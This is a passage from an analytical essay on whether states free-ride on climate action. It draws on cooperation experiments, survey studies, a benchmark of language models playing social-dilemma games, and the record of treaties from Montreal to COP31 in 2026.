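A student who contributes an expensive chip pays €1 and gets 5 cents back, for a net cost of 95 cents. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents. In a range of ten chips, one more chip is worth €1.50. The benefit equals the cost at a range of about 15.8 chips, so self-interested students can sustain cooperation only if the range is narrower than that.

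Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for a change in behaviour at this point:

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
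| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly and appear to come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the middle three rows. Cooperation broke down between widths of 10 and 20, as expected from the theory.

This suggests that scientists would have to locate a climate threshold very precisely to change what governments do. But the necessary precision depends on the stakes, which the experimenters chose. By the same calculation, if students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, cooperation would have been possible across the whole range from 100 to 200.

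Governments would also receive any warning late, after years of uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, simulated this with a ten-round game played in groups of six, with $40 for each player. A group whose contributions fell short of a threshold lost 90 percent of its remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and two sets of these groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed.

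| What players knew about the threshold | Average group contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

A precise warning seems to have helped, although the difference between three groups and seven is not statistically significant. Even with that warning, only two groups in ten reached the $132 needed to be safe, or $22 per player.

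The second row does not fit the usual account of free riding. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that self-interested players in that position would have given about $11 as a group, and that the best amount for the group was about $107. The actual players gave $101. Uncertainty reduced contributions by only 15 percent, but it cut the number of groups reaching $120 by two-thirds because many fell just below it. Success rates in threshold games can therefore make people look much less cooperative than they are. Unlike Barrett and Dannenberg's students, the players could also see and respond to each other's contributions in every round, as governments can.

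### Pledges and review

Under the Paris Agreement, governments review each other's progress towards their national pledges. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) imitated this process with 195 students in groups of five. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, catastrophe was certain and cost each member €20. Above 50 chips, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. In that range, each of the more expensive chips left the student who gave it 55 cents worse off but the group as a whole €1.25 better off.

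Some groups had no review. In the others, students graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after pledging, halfway through contributing or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Review raised the groups' targets and pledges more reliably than it raised their contributions. It worked best when it came at the end, with contributions 19 percent higher than without review and an average risk of catastrophe of 62 percent instead of 84 percent. Even that difference was not quite statistically significant. Students in these groups gave themselves an average grade of 2.4 and received 3.6 from the others. Among students who contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades, which could lead people to pledge less.

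Only 11 of the 39 groups had a better than even chance of avoiding catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg counted players as free riders if they gave five chips or fewer in the first of two stages. The 11 most successful groups had just one free rider among them, while the six worst groups averaged 1.66 each. Conditional cooperators who saw a free rider responded by giving less in the second stage. Review did little to prevent this because a bad grade carried no penalty.

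### Linking trade to a public good

In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2019), 600 students in groups of five decided whether to create a kind of climate club. Each student held a card that was worth 5 points if kept, or 2 points to every member of the group if handed in. A student was always 3 points better off keeping the card, but each member got 10 points if all five handed in their cards, compared with 5 if they all kept them.

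The students also earned points by trading. In the ordinary game, everyone traded with everyone else. In the linked game, students who handed in their cards traded only with each other, and so did those who kept them. Trade between the two groups therefore stopped in both directions, which amounts to the retaliation that Nordhaus assumed would not happen. If trade with each partner was worth 3 points, a student gained by handing in a card once three of the other four did so. If it was worth 1 point, the student gained only if all four did.

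After five rounds of the ordinary game, the groups voted on which game to play next, and they voted again every five rounds. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote was enough to link trade to contributions. Under the multilateral rule, linking took three votes if trade was worth 3 points and four if it was worth 1, and those who had voted for it then had to hand in their cards. After the last vote, the results were as follows:

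| Value of trade per partner | Rule | Groups that linked | Cards handed in by linked groups | Cards handed in by other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Unilateral | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| 3 points | Multilateral | 95% | 99% | 36% |
| 1 point | Unilateral | 75% | 72% | 18% |
| 1 point | Multilateral | 75% | 100% | 25% |

When trade was valuable, linking usually worked under either rule. When trade was less valuable, the unilateral rule was risky. Every group linked at the first opportunity, but students handed in only 58 percent of their cards and earned slightly less than before. Groups that failed this way seldom recovered. Under the multilateral rule, only 40 percent of groups linked at the first vote, but those groups handed in every card.

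Barrett and Dannenberg also tried a version that required a majority but left its supporters free to keep their cards. It did no better than the unilateral rule, so the advantage of the multilateral rule came from the binding promise, which the software enforced for five rounds. States have no exact equivalent, though a treaty that takes effect only once enough of them have ratified it comes close.

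### People playing an AI race

Experiments in which people play an AI race are still rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants recruited online each ran a company competing with one other company to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development, and could see the other's progress, earnings and previous move. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

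The main finding is that players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. This fits the race models in which the weaker side has the most to gain by taking risks. However, each company risked a setback only to itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether rivals would hold back to avoid a disaster that would hit them both.

Role-playing exercises are closer to real politics but are not controlled experiments. In Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), its developers found that tech firms generally end up racing, and that the firms stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Players may partly be acting out a story they already know, and without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the racing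 comes from the game's incentives.

### Do voters wait for other countries?

About half of the subjects in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment were conditional cooperators. If voters are like them, a government will find it hard to win support for costly climate policies while other countries do nothing.

*Improving Public Support for Climate Action Through Multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout 2021) reports a survey experiment in which 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom were asked about a national carbon tax. A random half were also told that other major economies had decided to introduce one. Support was 60 percent in that group and 53 percent among the rest.

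People may support climate policy more when other countries take part partly because they expect joint action to work better. When Bechtel and colleagues told respondents that experts thought the policy would prevent only a few of the harms of climate change, other countries' participation made almost no difference to support. But when they said it would prevent most of the harms, participation still raised support by about 6 points, which suggests that expected effectiveness isn't the whole explanation. Respondents also thought joint action would share the costs more fairly.

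A second experiment, which included the United States, asked people to choose between pairs of policy packages. High household costs at home reduced support by 17 points compared with low costs. Higher costs in other countries also reduced support, about a third as much. Neither free riding nor reciprocity easily explains this, since a voter who wanted to free ride or to see others do their share should have preferred other countries to pay more. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that respondents either feared pressure to match those costs or cared about the people who would bear them.

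Other studies, by contrast, suggest that support for costly climate policy does not meaningfully depend on what other countries do. Bechtel and colleagues cite Tingley and Tomz (2014) and Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) as examples. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries and concluded that the public wants climate action unconditionally.

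Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a meaningful effect. If other countries' participation never turns anyone against the tax, Bechtel and colleagues' figures imply that 53 percent approve of it in any case, 40 percent don't approve in any case, and 7 percent approve only if others join in. On these figures, most voters aren't conditional cooperators, but the 7 percent who are would matter a great deal to a government facing a close vote.

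The studies also differ in that Bechtel and colleagues told people that other countries had decided to act, while Aklin and colleagues studied what governments promise. Aklin and colleagues found that a government's unconditional pledge raised support for ambitious policy in other countries, but an offer to do more if others did more did not. Countries seeking money or technology won support abroad only if they combined their conditional pledges with ambitious unconditional ones. In most countries, people wanted their own government to attach conditions to part of its pledge only if it had already promised, without conditions, at least the average cut needed to prevent dangerous warming.

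These findings are compatible with the 7-point effect. Voters may respond to other countries' commitments without wanting their own government to bargain over them. Bechtel and colleagues may also have underestimated the effect of other countries refusing to act, because the question about a country acting alone did not mention other countries, and some respondents may have assumed that those countries would act too.

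None of this shows how voters would respond to a rival. Respondents asked about "other major economies" could think of friendly neighbours as easily as China. Whether the other country is a rival could matter a lot for AI, since a country that pauses alone may fear losing its lead as well as doing more than its share. Polls that show concern about AI do not measure this effect. To measure it, a survey would have to tell some respondents that China had accepted the same limit and others that it had refused.

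### Language models as players

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on similar games in 1,535 written scenarios, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. The models chose what was best for both sides 61 percent of the time overall, but only 47 percent in prisoner's dilemmas and 57 percent in assurance games. This is weak evidence about states, because GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, wrote the scenarios, and in the main results each model played against a copy of itself. The results also varied widely between models. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. When given only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, without the story, the models defected about 91 percent of the time. In scenarios where the players only had to pick the same option, changing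 the order of the options lowered success by about 10 points. The benchmark may matter more if governments start asking such systems for advice.

### From volunteers to governments

Governments act on behalf of other people, and that alone may change behaviour. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, some groups of six played a collective-risk game for themselves. In others, each of the six players represented a group that was watching. The experimenters picked the representatives at random for the first game, in which 60 percent of the groups playing for themselves reached the target, compared with 33 percent of the groups of representatives. The representatives also gave less, perhaps because they felt more competitive. The difference in contributions disappeared in later games, when groups could choose their representatives, so it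 may not be a lasting effect of acting for others.

Governments also have advantages over students in a laboratory, since they can negotiate for years, pay each other and write their own rules. But they cannot see each other's efforts as clearly as the students can, and nobody tells them the payoffs. It is therefore hard to say whether the experiments make cooperation look too easy or too difficult.

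The climate games also leave out rivalry. The players are anonymous students with no history of conflict, and none can use an extra €10 to threaten another later. The games can show that uncertainty or inequality makes cooperation harder among people who are not rivals, but not how much harder cooperation would be between two powers that fear each other.

Survey respondents are even further from the decision. They can approve of a carbon tax in a questionnaire without having to pay it, and a government may reject a tax that 60 percent of voters support if the other 40 percent, or a single powerful industry, care more about it.

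## The record of climate agreements

Governments have been making treaties to protect the atmosphere since the 1980s. The most successful concerned the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Negotiators later borrowed parts of that treaty's design for climate agreements.

### The Montreal Protocol

By the mid-1980s, scientists had strong evidence that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in many refrigerators, foams and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, while developing countries got ten more years. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. A UN scientific assessment published in 2023 projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

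The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had cut them. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency made in the 1980s. The agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Making the same cuts alone would still have brought it $1,373 billion in benefits. The United States therefore resembled the large state in Olson's theory, which gains enough from a public good to provide it without help, and did not face a prisoner's dilemma over ozone.

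Other states had weaker reasons to join, but the Montreal Protocol added an incentive by restricting trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, so a country that stayed out would lose export markets. Barrett gives this threat much of the credit for the protocol's wide membership, which makes the protocol the closest real example of a climate club. But because nearly every state joined, members rarely had to carry out the threat, so the evidence for its effect is indirect.

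China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. In 1990 its members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Substitutes for CFCs also made compliance cheaper. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, which could expect to sell the replacements, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that some Europeans suspected the Americans of using the ozone scare to win a commercial advantage. This concern about relative gains arose between allies. The Soviet Union, the United States' actual rival, joined after winning a clause that let it finish CFC factories it had already started.

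A member can leave the Montreal Protocol on one year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but no state has ever done so. The climate treaties have very similar exit clauses, so stricter exit rules cannot explain the protocol's success.

Outsiders can also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan then helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after a Chinese crackdown.

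### From Rio to Kyoto

The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change set a general goal but imposed almost no obligations to cut emissions. The George H. W. Bush administration refused to accept binding limits, so industrial countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Senate approved the convention that October. By 2000, American emissions were roughly 15 percent above the 1990 level.

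Two features of the convention shaped later climate negotiations. First, it gives rich countries the duty to lead, under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Second, its parties have never agreed on a voting rule, so the annual conference of the parties (COP) normally needs consensus for important decisions.

In 1995 the parties agreed to negotiate binding targets for industrial countries only. In July 1997, before the talks had finished, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that bound rich countries unless developing countries also accepted limits over the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, did not meet the condition on developing countries. It required industrial countries to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, on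 average, between 2008 and 2012. The target for the United States was a 7 percent cut, while China and India had no targets.

President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, complaining that it exempted 80 percent of the world. In their unanimous resolution, the senators had presented themselves as conditional cooperators, willing to accept limits on emissions if developing countries did too. Some may only have wanted a respectable reason to oppose a costly treaty, and there is no way to tell from a unanimous vote which ones did. Their objection to exempting developing countries did have substance, since China's emissions roughly tripled between 1997 and 2012.

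Sunstein's comparison suggests another reason for the refusal. An estimate from around 2000 put Kyoto's cost to the United States at $325 billion and its benefits at $12 billion. Models of that period assumed much less damage from warming than many later ones do, and cost estimates also varied widely. But even a benefit ten times larger would have left the United States worse off, whereas it had gained from acting alone on CFCs.

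The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the industrial countries that ratified it had produced at least 55 percent of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, the treaty could not reach that threshold unless Russia ratified. Russia did so in autumn 2004, in return for the European Union's support for its entry into the World Trade Organization, on terms the two had settled that May. The treaty required little of Russia, because its emissions had already fallen far below its target when Soviet industry collapsed.

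Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. In December 2011 Canada gave notice of withdrawal, and its environment minister said that staying in would mean paying about $14 billion for other countries' emissions credits. The withdrawal took effect two weeks before the target period ended. A country that missed its Kyoto target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period, but no country had to accept a target for that period. As Barrett described, a treaty can punish cheating only as far as it can deter leaving.

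### Copenhagen and the 2014 announcement

Governments hoped to agree on Kyoto's successor at Copenhagen in December 2009. On the last night, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a three-page accord without the Europeans in the room. A few states, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected to the text and to how the five had produced it, so the conference could only "take note" of it.

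The accord nevertheless established the approach that the Paris Agreement later adopted. Countries that produced more than four-fifths of the world's emissions set their own targets for 2020. Rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. As with later failures, participants disagreed about who was to blame. Some accused China of insisting on the removal of long-term targets, even ones that would have bound only rich countries. Others said rich countries had offered too little.

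In November 2014, the two largest emitters announced targets together in Beijing. President Obama said the United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025, and President Xi said China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Neither promise was legally binding, but China had never before named a date for its emissions to stop growing, and doing so partly answered the Senate's old complaint.

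Relations between the two countries were poor in other respects. Six months earlier, the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and the two governments were in dispute over the South China Sea. Rivalry did not prevent the announcement, but how much each promise depended on the other is less clear. China was also trying to clean up the air in its cities, so it had its own reasons to burn less coal.

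### Pledges and review under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement replaced negotiated targets with pledges that each country sets for itself. Every party, rich or poor, must submit a new pledge every five years, and each pledge should go further than the last. The common goal is to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement legally requires parties to submit pledges and report on their progress, but not to achieve what they pledged.

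The Paris Agreement left emissions targets non-binding partly to avoid a vote in the US Senate. A treaty with binding targets would have needed a two-thirds majority there, which nobody expected it to get. In the final hours of the negotiations, American lawyers noticed that one sentence of the draft said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, which would have created a legal duty. The French hosts changed the word to "should", so President Obama could join on his own authority.

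Under the Paris Agreement, experts and other governments review each country's reports, and every five years the parties assess their joint progress in a "global stocktake". A committee oversees compliance but cannot impose penalties. The first stocktake, at COP28 in Dubai in 2023, produced a call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels", a phrase the parties disputed again in 2026.

Under this system almost every state takes part, which Kyoto never achieved. But a government can take part by promising what it would have done anyway. In 2025 China pledged to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects China's existing policies to cut its energy-related carbon dioxide emissions by 1.9 billion tonnes by then, or about 15 percent of the recent level.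 If that is right, China is likely to beat its pledge, and the pledge may have changed little.

### The American withdrawals

A president could easily join the Paris Agreement, which also made it easy for the next one to leave. Once the agreement has been in effect for a party for three years, that party may give notice of withdrawal, and it leaves one year later.

| Step by the United States | Notice given | Took or takes effect |
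|---|---|---|
| First withdrawal from Paris | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Return to Paris | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Second withdrawal from Paris | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Withdrawal from the 1992 convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

President Trump announced the first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2017, but, as World Nuclear News' *USA formally withdraws from Paris Agreement* explains, a three-year waiting period prevented the United States from giving formal notice until late 2019. The exit took effect the day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost, and lasted 107 days, according to the dates in 21st Century Chronicle. The waiting period had already passed by the time of the second withdrawal, so the official treaty notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), set the exit for exactly one year after notification.

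Leaving the convention goes further than leaving the Paris Agreement. E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026) reports that no country had left it before. The depositary's notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date the withdrawal takes effect, so in December 2026 the United States was still legally a party to the convention, though no longer to Paris. Because only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, a future president would have to rejoin the convention before returning to Paris. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still be enough for rejoining.

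The presidential memorandum behind the withdrawal, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), lists 66 bodies, including the UN's scientific panel on climate change and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. Its only stated reason is that membership is contrary to American interests. It contains no argument about free riding by others or about China. Trump has also called climate change a "con job", according to the Council on Foreign Relations news brief *The United States Exits Paris Agreement*.

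A government that believes there is no danger is not free riding in the usual sense, because it does not want the public good. The dates in the table also follow changes of party in the White House much more closely than changes in US-China relations, which were bad under both parties. This pattern fits Aklin and Mildenberger's view that domestic conflicts drive climate policy, though a single country's record cannot confirm it.

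### The shipping plan

In 2025 the United States went beyond leaving agreements and tried to stop other countries from making one. International shipping produces about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gases. In April 2025 the members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft "Net-Zero Framework" by 63 votes to 16. Ships would have had to use steadily cleaner fuel or pay for emissions above a limit, and the money would have gone to help developing countries cut emissions from their shipping. The framework would have created the first global charge on greenhouse gases.

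Governments still had to adopt the rules formally. Before they met in October 2025, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee on shipping emissions (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026). Governments then voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year.

*IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework came through another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact. But in December the IMO called off the session that was to adopt it. *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had again threatened sanctions, this time on ships and cargo from states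 that supported the plan. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, gave a different reason, saying that members wanted a compromise and that forcing a decision could make the rules harder to carry out, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026).

Delegates approved a three-page outline for new negotiations instead. The original plan had two sets of fuel targets, and what a ship paid depended on which it missed. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline starts with a single set and does not specify the numbers. It also includes a proposal from a group of states, including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, to let companies that missed their targets invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. They might then earn a return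 for exceeding the limit. The rules would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Dominguez stressed that even this was "not agreed text". Tuvalu, one of the Pacific islands most at risk from rising seas, said it might take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

The United States reversed the logic of a climate club by threatening penalties to keep other states from joining. Nordhaus had assumed that outsiders would not even retaliate against a club's tariffs, so the threats are a serious reason for caution about his results. It is less certain that they decided the outcome. The October 2025 motion to postpone would have failed if five of the states that supported it had voted against it, so pressure on a few governments could have been enough. But several large flag states, where many of the world's ships are registered, also opposed the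 plan, and shipping costs gave some countries their own reasons to hesitate.

China backed the framework along with the EU, Brazil and the small islands, while the United States worked against it with Saudi Arabia and other oil producers. Great-power rivals do not usually divide this way, and an interest in selling oil explains the division better than fear of China does.

### The European carbon border tax

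The EU has tried to raise the price of emissions abroad on its own, and this has also caused a dispute. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has applied since January 2026 to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must pay about the same price for the emissions from making these goods as European producers do, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. European governments say that without the charge, factories would move to countries with weaker rules.

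Brazil, South Africa, India and China, which negotiate together as the BASIC group, see the carbon border tax as protectionism. At the opening of COP31 they argued that such taxes undermine developing countries' efforts against climate change, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026). The objection has some basis in the 1992 convention, which says that climate measures should not be a disguised restriction on trade. The convention also gives rich countries the greater responsibility, whereas the tax treats a ton of steel from India like a ton from Japan. Russia filed a complaint against the tax at the WTO in 2025.

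Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026) notes that China helped secure a "dialogue" on trade measures at COP30 in 2025, though it took place mostly in technical meetings. In 2026 it was the African countries that asked, unsuccessfully, to put trade on the agenda.

Both sides could be partly right, because a tax that protects the climate can also protect steelmakers. Foreign governments cannot easily tell which purpose mattered more to its designers. Jervis described the same difficulty with weapons that can be used for both attack and defence. The tax may also give other countries a reason to price carbon themselves and keep the revenue. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, but it was already planning to do so before the EU adopted the tax.

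### COP31 in Antalya

The 2026 climate conference opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November and ended on 22 November, two days late. Turkey hosted, and Australia led the negotiations. Their proposed summary agreement, the "Antalya Pact", failed on the last day.

The draft repeated the 1.5°C goal, called for deep and rapid emissions cuts, and set a target for electricity to supply 35 percent of the energy consumers use by 2035. But it did not mention a move away from fossil fuels, and Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, points out that it no longer tied the electricity target to the earlier goal of tripling renewable power. The link matters because a country can electrify its factories and cars with power from coal.

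The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the draft COP31 cover deal, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Panama was among them, as allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026) reports. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, said it would not endorse a pact that "does not even mention fossil fuels" (quoted in Deng, *COP31 draft sidesteps fossil fuels as climate finance divides persist*, 2026), so on this account the pact failed because it was too weak.

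*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for the pact's collapse. Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, an advocacy group whose positions are close to those of many developing countries, and rely largely on unnamed sources. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact included a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, and claimed that 130 countries supported the roadmap. They reply that by their count more than 100 countries did not, including the Arab and African groups and the Like-minded Developing Countries. Many developing countries were ready to accept the pact even though it offered them little money.

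The convention has only 198 parties, so the two counts cannot both be right as they stand. Some countries must have supported the roadmap while their negotiating groups did not. The small island states were divided in this way.

The accounts differ mainly about which side should have given way. Under a consensus rule, a state that insists on a phrase and a state that refuses it can each block an agreement. The talks resembled a game of chicken, and after two weeks neither side had given way. The parties had already agreed to language on fossil fuels in Dubai three years earlier, so calling the EU the one that blocked the pact is reasonable only if the final draft is the starting point. Still, the EU would have lost little by accepting the weak text, since the pact would not have obliged anyone to burn more coal. Its refusal makes sense if it thought that a pact without the phrase would weaken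 the Dubai agreement.

The parties still adopted decisions on several other matters, including adaptation and support for workers in declining industries. Outside the formal negotiations, around 80 countries signed up to the 35 percent electricity target. A voluntary group like this avoids the consensus rule, so countries outside it cannot veto its target. But nobody can hold its members to the target, and the countries that signed may be those that expected to reach it anyway.

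### China's role and the part played by rivalry

China's delegation said it held more than 50 bilateral meetings with ministers and others to help bridge differences. Its leader, Li Gao, expressed deep disappointment at the result and warned against "mutual recriminations", according to Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026). Global Times is state-run and was reporting an official's view of China's own work, but Carbon Brief's briefing of 26 November also describes China as trying to salvage the talks.

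China said at the opening of the conference that a signal of solidarity was "more important than specific problems". It belongs to the Like-minded Developing Countries, one of the groups that opposed the fossil-fuel roadmap. It therefore seems to have wanted an agreement, but not the one the EU sought. Before the conference, Kate Logan, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, had predicted that China might be content with a meeting without drama that achieved little.

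The central dispute at Antalya was between the EU and its allies and a large group of developing and oil-producing countries. Rivalry between the United States and China does not explain this dispute, but it may have had an indirect effect. Logan writes that Chinese officials worry about facing more pressure now that the United States is leaving, and China still insists that developed countries lead on finance. The EU is reluctant to pay a larger share while China does not. Each may be waiting for the other to give way, as in a war of attrition. Economic competition also made the border tax harder to discuss.

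Better relations between the great powers would not necessarily help the climate. On 19 November, while negotiators in Antalya were still arguing about fossil fuels, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed at a summit of Pacific economies to increase the production and supply of refined oil products. Their declaration had no timetable, and analysts doubted that China would act on it soon, but it shows rivals cooperating on something that would raise emissions.

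### Pledges and temperature goals

The UN Environment Programme measures the gap between what governments have promised and what their goals require. Its October 2026 report, excerpted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), put global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. It concluded that warming will exceed 1.5°C and that the remaining task is to keep the excess small and temporary. In the best scenario it still considers possible, warming would probably peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C or less by 2100.

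| Change in global emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the best remaining scenario | −18% | −45% |
| If countries fully carry out their new pledges | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |

Even if countries also met the pledges that depend on outside help, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes a year above that scenario and 6 billion above the level for staying below 2°C. The first gap would have been 25 billion tonnes under the previous year's scenario. It is smaller now because the new scenario starts later and allows a longer period above 1.5°C, so the change does not indicate progress.

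*Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, published by Eco-Business, reports that the pledges put the world on track for about 2.6°C of warming this century, and current policies for 2.8°C. The UN programme also found that climate policies were reducing emissions and that solar and wind power had grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts made when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Governments have still promised too little to meet their own goal, but the reason could be free riding, domestic opposition or doubt that the goal was ever realistic.

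### What case histories cannot prove

The Montreal and Kyoto protocols are the most popular comparison in this history, but they differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered most. Montreal had trade measures, a fund for poorer countries, cheap substitutes and a leading power that would have gained by acting alone. Kyoto had no trade measures, placed no limits on China or India, and concerned fuels that ran most of the world economy. A treaty that copied Montreal's trade measures might still fail if the cuts were expensive.

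Treaties also differ in how hard they are to keep because states choose the terms. Nearly all the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, some by buying credits, but countries that expected to miss theirs badly could leave. Governments may have accepted the Montreal Protocol's demanding terms because they already thought they could meet them.

The effect of joining or leaving a climate agreement is hard to determine because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. American emissions fell during the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, but that withdrawal was short and took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the Senate had approved the Kyoto Protocol, a later president might still have ignored it. The effect of rivalry is also hard to determine, since there is no record of climate talks between the same great powers without it.

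Motives are just as hard to establish. The 95 senators, the shipping delegates who voted for delay and the ministers who rejected the Antalya Pact all gave public reasons, but they also had an interest in how those reasons sounded. Historians may eventually settle some of these cases from private records, as they have for older diplomacy.

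## Statistical tests: do states free-ride, and do treaties change what they do?

Researchers have looked for signs of free riding in data on climate laws, carbon prices, pledges and emissions. Most have not found the pattern they expected, but they disagree about what pattern free riding should produce.

### What free riding predicts

In their 2020 article, Aklin and Mildenberger drew three predictions from the theory of collective action: governments would do more when others did more, relax their policies when a large emitter defected, and do little until some institution could deter free riding. They found little support for any of these. Governments seemed to adopt climate policies regardless of what others did, and with or without a treaty that dealt with free riding.

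Some well-known cases fit this view. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden did so in 1991, before any climate treaty existed. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, four years after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

Aklin and Mildenberger proposed that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within countries between its winners and losers. Suppose that in the ten-state example, a cut takes 5 from a country's coal and heavy industry and gives 1.5 to its clean-energy firms, for the same net cost of 3.5. A government that depends on the coal industry will refuse to cut even if the other nine states do, while one that depends on the clean-energy firms will cut even if no other state does. Policy would then change when one kind of government replaces the other, as has happened in the United States.

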